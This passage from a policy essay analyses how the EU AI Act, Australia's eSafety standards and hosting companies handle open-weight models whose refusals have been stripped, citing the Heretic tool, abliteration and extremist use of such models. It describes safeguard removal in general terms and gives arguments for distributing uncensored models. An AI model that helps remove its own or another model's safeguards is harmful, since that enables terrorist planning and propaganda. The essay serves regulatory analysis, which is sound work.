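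A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training text so the model never learns it. OpenAI took this approach with its open-weight GPT-OSS models. NPR cites early research that found filtering out material on biological weapons reduced how often a model gave harmful information. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, warns that such a model could be "naive" and fail to recognise malicious requests.

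Filtering training data is a more durable safeguard than training a model to refuse, because removing the refusal doesn't restore knowledge the model never had. It suits specialised subjects such as biological weapons, but is less suitable for conventional explosives, which overlap with ordinary chemistry, mining and history. A user could also paste the missing information into the conversation. Filtering would do almost nothing about propaganda, because translating a sermon about jihad takes the same general ability as translating any other sermon.

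Researchers are also trying to build refusals that survive alteration, perhaps by making their removal ruin the rest of the model. If they succeed, a duty to use such safeguards could prevent much of the help with weapons and planning that people now get from models whose refusals have been removed. No developer has yet convincingly shown that its safeguards can withstand determined attempts to remove them, so a law that required such resistance today would effectively ban the release of capable open models.

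The antisemitic chatbots on 4chan would have been difficult to prevent by any of these means. Their makers wanted a model to imitate hateful writing, and almost any capable language model can learn a style from enough examples.

### The EU's exemption for open models

Under a narrow exemption in the EU AI Act, developers of open-source general-purpose models don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or give information to companies that build on their models. To qualify, they must publish the weights and use a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material.

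A developer must do more than publish a model's weights to qualify for the exemption. Guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025 exclude licences that allow only research or that impose extra conditions on services with many users. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so it probably doesn't qualify. Whether a model qualifies matters little for extremist use, because neither the duties the exemption removes nor those it leaves in place deal with terrorism.

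The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, so the developer of an open model above the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations normally has the same duties to assess and reduce risks as the developer of a closed one. Under the code of practice, developers should also consider how easily their safeguards can be removed.

Many of the models an extremist could run at home fall below that threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations used in training as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For a laptop-sized model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that gives about 7 × 10²³ calculations, a fourteenth of the threshold. Llama 3.3, the model the Financial Times stripped, has 70 billion weights and is also below the threshold, at about 6 × 10²⁴. The Commission can designate a model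 below the threshold as a systemic risk, but this isn't automatic.

A separate exemption covers finished AI systems released under open-source licences, but it doesn't excuse them from the Act's rules on marking AI-made output. A company that releases an open image generator must therefore build in marking, though a skilled user may be able to switch it off in a local copy.

### When does altering a model create duties?

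Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider under the AI Act, with duties of their own. The Commission's guidelines suggest this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than that. If the original was trained with 10²⁵ calculations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A fast AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so a single chip would need more than a century to do that many. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes.

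The test measures how much work went into a modification, which is a sensible way to decide who should write a model's documentation. It is a poor guide to danger, because removing a model's refusals takes little work. A hobbyist who publishes a model with its refusals removed will almost never become a provider under this test, while a company that extensively trains a model on Estonian law might.

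Lawmakers could add a second test based on purpose, such as whether someone published a version mainly to remove the model's safeguards. They would also need to protect researchers who do this to study safety. Even then, many people who upload these versions use pseudonyms and may live outside the EU, so a regulator would usually find it easier to deal with the website that hosts the files.

### Australia's rules for model repositories

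Australia has gone further than the EU in regulating those websites. eSafety's legally binding *Designated Internet Services* standard (2024) took effect on 22 December 2024. It defines a "model distribution platform" as a service that lets users upload machine learning models and whose purposes include making models available.

The standard also covers generative AI services that can produce "high impact" material, the most extreme kinds under Australia's classification system. A service falls outside this category if its controls make the risk of producing it immaterial. Both kinds of service have duties about "pro-terror" material, which includes instructions for a terrorist act, encouragement to commit one, and praise that creates a substantial risk of leading someone to commit one.

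| Duty concerning pro-terror material | Model distribution platform | High-impact generative AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Ban it in the terms of use | Yes | Yes |
| Make uploaders take steps to stop their models generating it | Yes | No |
| Act on learning that someone has used the service or a model to generate it | Yes, which can mean limiting access to the model | Yes |
| Look for known examples | No | Yes |
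| Tell the police if it shows a serious and immediate threat to life in Australia | Yes | Yes |

The standard covers more than most chatbot laws because it explicitly includes terrorist material and has no 50-casualty threshold. But it would still miss a lot of material. A mildly worded leaflet or an image of a lion with no slogan would probably not count as pro-terror, and the standard excludes material that people could reasonably take to be public debate, entertainment or satire.

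The main weakness for local models is how a repository learns of misuse. Once somebody has downloaded a model, its output is generally outside the standard unless that person puts it back on the service. The repository has to act when it becomes aware that a user has generated pro-terror material with a model, but it can't see private use, so it will usually depend on the police, researchers or complaints to learn of it.

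A researcher in Australia could give a repository that awareness by testing a stripped model and reporting the results. But they could probably get at least one bad answer from many unaltered models too, so the standard depends heavily on what counts as "appropriate" action. A repository must weigh how far an action would reduce the risk and whether it is proportionate. These factors could justify removing a stripped model but leaving up the original.

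In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) identify a deeper problem for repositories: an AI system can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool. A moderator can watch a video and decide whether it praises a terrorist, but a model file has no single message to judge. The same model, stripped of its safeguards, could help either a novelist or a bomber.

### Has Australia enforced them?

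Hugging Face changed its terms of service in 2025 after Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, raised concerns. Account holders must now take steps to reduce the risk that models they upload will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and fails to act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety's examples concerned child sexual exploitation and fake nude images, not terrorism.

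The new terms appear to have had limited effect on stripped models. A person who uploads a model because it no longer refuses anything would struggle to show that they had reduced the risk of pro-terror output. Yet more than 6,500 models with such labels were on the site in July 2026, months after the change. Some creators make users accept conditions before downloading, which might count as a small step to reduce that risk.

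Hugging Face does remove some models. Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 it took down one that its creator had advertised for offensive cyberattacks, but left up others with similar descriptions, including some by the same creator. The company did not answer questions about the difference. Its policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but doesn't clearly cover a model altered only to stop it refusing requests.

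The regulator has also disagreed with GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts Heretic. In letters from May and June 2025 that eSafety (2026) later released, GitHub argued that it was not a model distribution platform because its file-size limits make it unsuitable for large models. It also said it could not detect misuse of models it did not run. The regulator replied that a service can count as a model distribution platform even if distributing models is only one of its purposes, and that the limits made uploading large models difficult but not impossible.

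The regulator also argued that "models" include supporting code, such as scripts for training models or using ones stored elsewhere. That reading might, at a stretch, cover a tool like Heretic, which alters other people's models but contains none. The difficulty is that the duty to act depends on someone having used a model to generate pro-terror material, and Heretic itself generates nothing. GitHub told the Financial Times that it doesn't ban code merely because someone could use it to develop malware, since such code can have educational value. The released letters don't show how the dispute over GitHub's classification ended.

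### Australia's new duty of care

These rules may soon change. In November 2026, Australia's parliament passed a law that gives online services a general duty of care towards their users. The law lets users sue and sets fines of up to 5% of global revenue, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* lists AI chatbot providers among the companies the law covers.

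The Australian Government's September draft of the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) contained a schedule that would repeal the existing industry codes and standards. The law firm Mallesons also expected the new regime to replace them, in its summary *Digital duty of care* (2026). The government planned to incorporate existing rules into the new duty over a one-year transition, according to Biometric Update's *Australia builds enforcement layer behind age assurance laws*.

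The government's reasons for a general duty are sound for large social media companies. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* explains that a review found codes, standards and removal powers were no longer enough to deal with the scale and complexity of online harms. Such a duty makes companies look for risks before anyone complains.

A general duty could be stronger than the present standard for model repositories if it required Hugging Face to look for stripped models instead of waiting for reports. But it could also be weaker, because it might omit the specific rule about what uploaders must do, which is one of the few legal provisions anywhere aimed at how people share altered models. Much will depend on the guidance accompanying the new duty. The first powers to take effect concern other problems, including apps that generate fake nude images (Telecompaper's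 *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*).

Rules elsewhere are less specific. The EU's Digital Services Act probably covers model repositories as hosts, but its duty to act on illegal content applies only if the model file is itself illegal, and no EU-wide law bans a model for failing to refuse harmful requests. Britain's new power over AI services applies to services that can generate content, so it may not cover a website that only offers files for download.

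### Hosts and app makers

A group that wants to use the most capable model with its safeguards removed will often lack the hardware to run it and have to use somebody else's servers. This gives hosting companies more influence than the ease of downloading suggests. Even a company that only rents out the server can check who the customer is and end the contract after a credible report of misuse.

Duties could require companies that offer the public models stripped of their safeguards to apply their own filters, and require server companies to investigate reports that a customer is running a service for terrorists. These duties would have applied to Uncensored AI, the platform named in a pro-Islamic State chat room, but they would not reach a small model running on a laptop. Requiring server companies to read everything on the servers they rent out would be a mistake, because hospitals, banks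 and governments rent them too.

Australia's standard divides responsibility in a similar way. A separate code covers companies that only supply servers, and the standard gives the lightest duties to companies that supply models for other businesses to build into their products. Most of the duties fall on the company that offers the finished app to the public, whether its model is open or closed. This suits open models well, because the app maker can add filters that the downloaded weights lack.

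Enforcement against an app maker can work across borders. In September 2025, Australia's regulator formally warned a British company whose services people had used to create sexual images of schoolchildren. The services were receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and by November the company had withdrawn them from the country. The case didn't involve extremism, but a regulator could use the same approach against a public chatbot that helped people plan attacks, if the regulator could identify the operator.

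The maker of an app that runs entirely on the user's computer can do much less about misuse. It could build in warnings or filters, but the user could switch to another program. Requiring the app to report conversations would take away the privacy that many people want from a local model.

### Posted output and criminal law

If someone posts a local model's output online, the platform hosting it can see it. The platform has the same power to remove an AI-made video whether it was made with Viggle or on a laptop with a model whose safeguards have been removed, so its existing duties cover the output of local models without any change in the law.

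Platforms lack information about new tactics, since no AI company can warn them about requests it never saw. Czerwinsky and Macdonald recommend regular channels for AI developers, social media companies and researchers to share warning signs. In early 2026, GIFCT set up a group for its members to share such signals. These channels could help platforms recognise propaganda from local models, but not private translation or attack research.

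Criminal law applies to users however they access a model, but the police are less likely to learn in advance about someone running one locally, because no company can alert them. If the police seize the computer for another reason, saved conversations could be good evidence.

Prosecutors would have more difficulty with someone who merely owned a stripped model. Britain bans collecting information likely to be useful to terrorists, and a model's weights may encode some. But the weights also encode a great deal of harmless information, and unaltered models contain much of the same material. Criminalizing possession of general-purpose models would affect many hobbyists and researchers. Saved attack instructions are a much better basis for a charge.

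### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open models point to uses that commercial services neglect. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, describes a broadcaster in New Zealand building speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model and released all of it. People who run their own copy don't have to send private information to a foreign company or worry that it will raise the price or withdraw the model.

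These benefits depend on people being able to download and adapt models, so they are a strong argument against banning open weights. They are a weak argument for distributing versions with their safeguards removed, because they don't require a model that will comply with any request.

Weidmann defends the stripped versions themselves. He describes AI as a tool for retrieving information, much like a search engine, and argues that criminal use comes with being a tool. He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, which he says creates a "stifling intellectual climate". More broadly, he expects the existing power structure to become permanent if governments and large companies have unrestricted models and nobody else does.

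His complaint about refusals has some merit. Companies do refuse lawful requests, and a historian of terrorism shouldn't need a corporation's permission to ask about it. Others see legitimate uses for models stripped of safeguards. Schwartz mentions catching criminals and researching cybersecurity, and Hunter says police could use them to simulate possible attacks.

The comparison with a search engine is less convincing. About a third of the answers in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark gave more help than a web search would, and a model's answer can also praise a user's plan to build a bomb, which search engines don't do. Weidmann's argument about power supports access to open models better than it supports removing their refusals. A citizen with an unaltered open model already has most of its abilities, and it's hard to see how help with a bombing would make the balance of power fairer.

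Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering models without safeguards to everyone. Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

Tech Against Terrorism opposes a ban on open models but argues that "the proportionate intervention is at the distribution and evaluation layers". It wants developers to test for terrorist misuse before release, and governments to track the circulation of models stripped of their safeguards and treat it as a major national security concern. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it.

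That position fits the evidence better than either a ban or no rules. A ban would take useful models from millions of people while leaving existing copies in circulation, and publicly documented extremist use of altered local models is still rare. Duties on large repositories would affect ordinary users little. They could first cover models advertised for violence or other serious crime, and let verified researchers access models stripped of safeguards under stricter conditions.

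Such duties would mainly deter casual users, such as a teenager fascinated with killers who might not look beyond the first page of search results. A committed group with one technically skilled member would probably still obtain an abliterated model. Weidmann is already working to keep Heretic available in case platforms take such models down, and people can share files through smaller websites or directly with one another.
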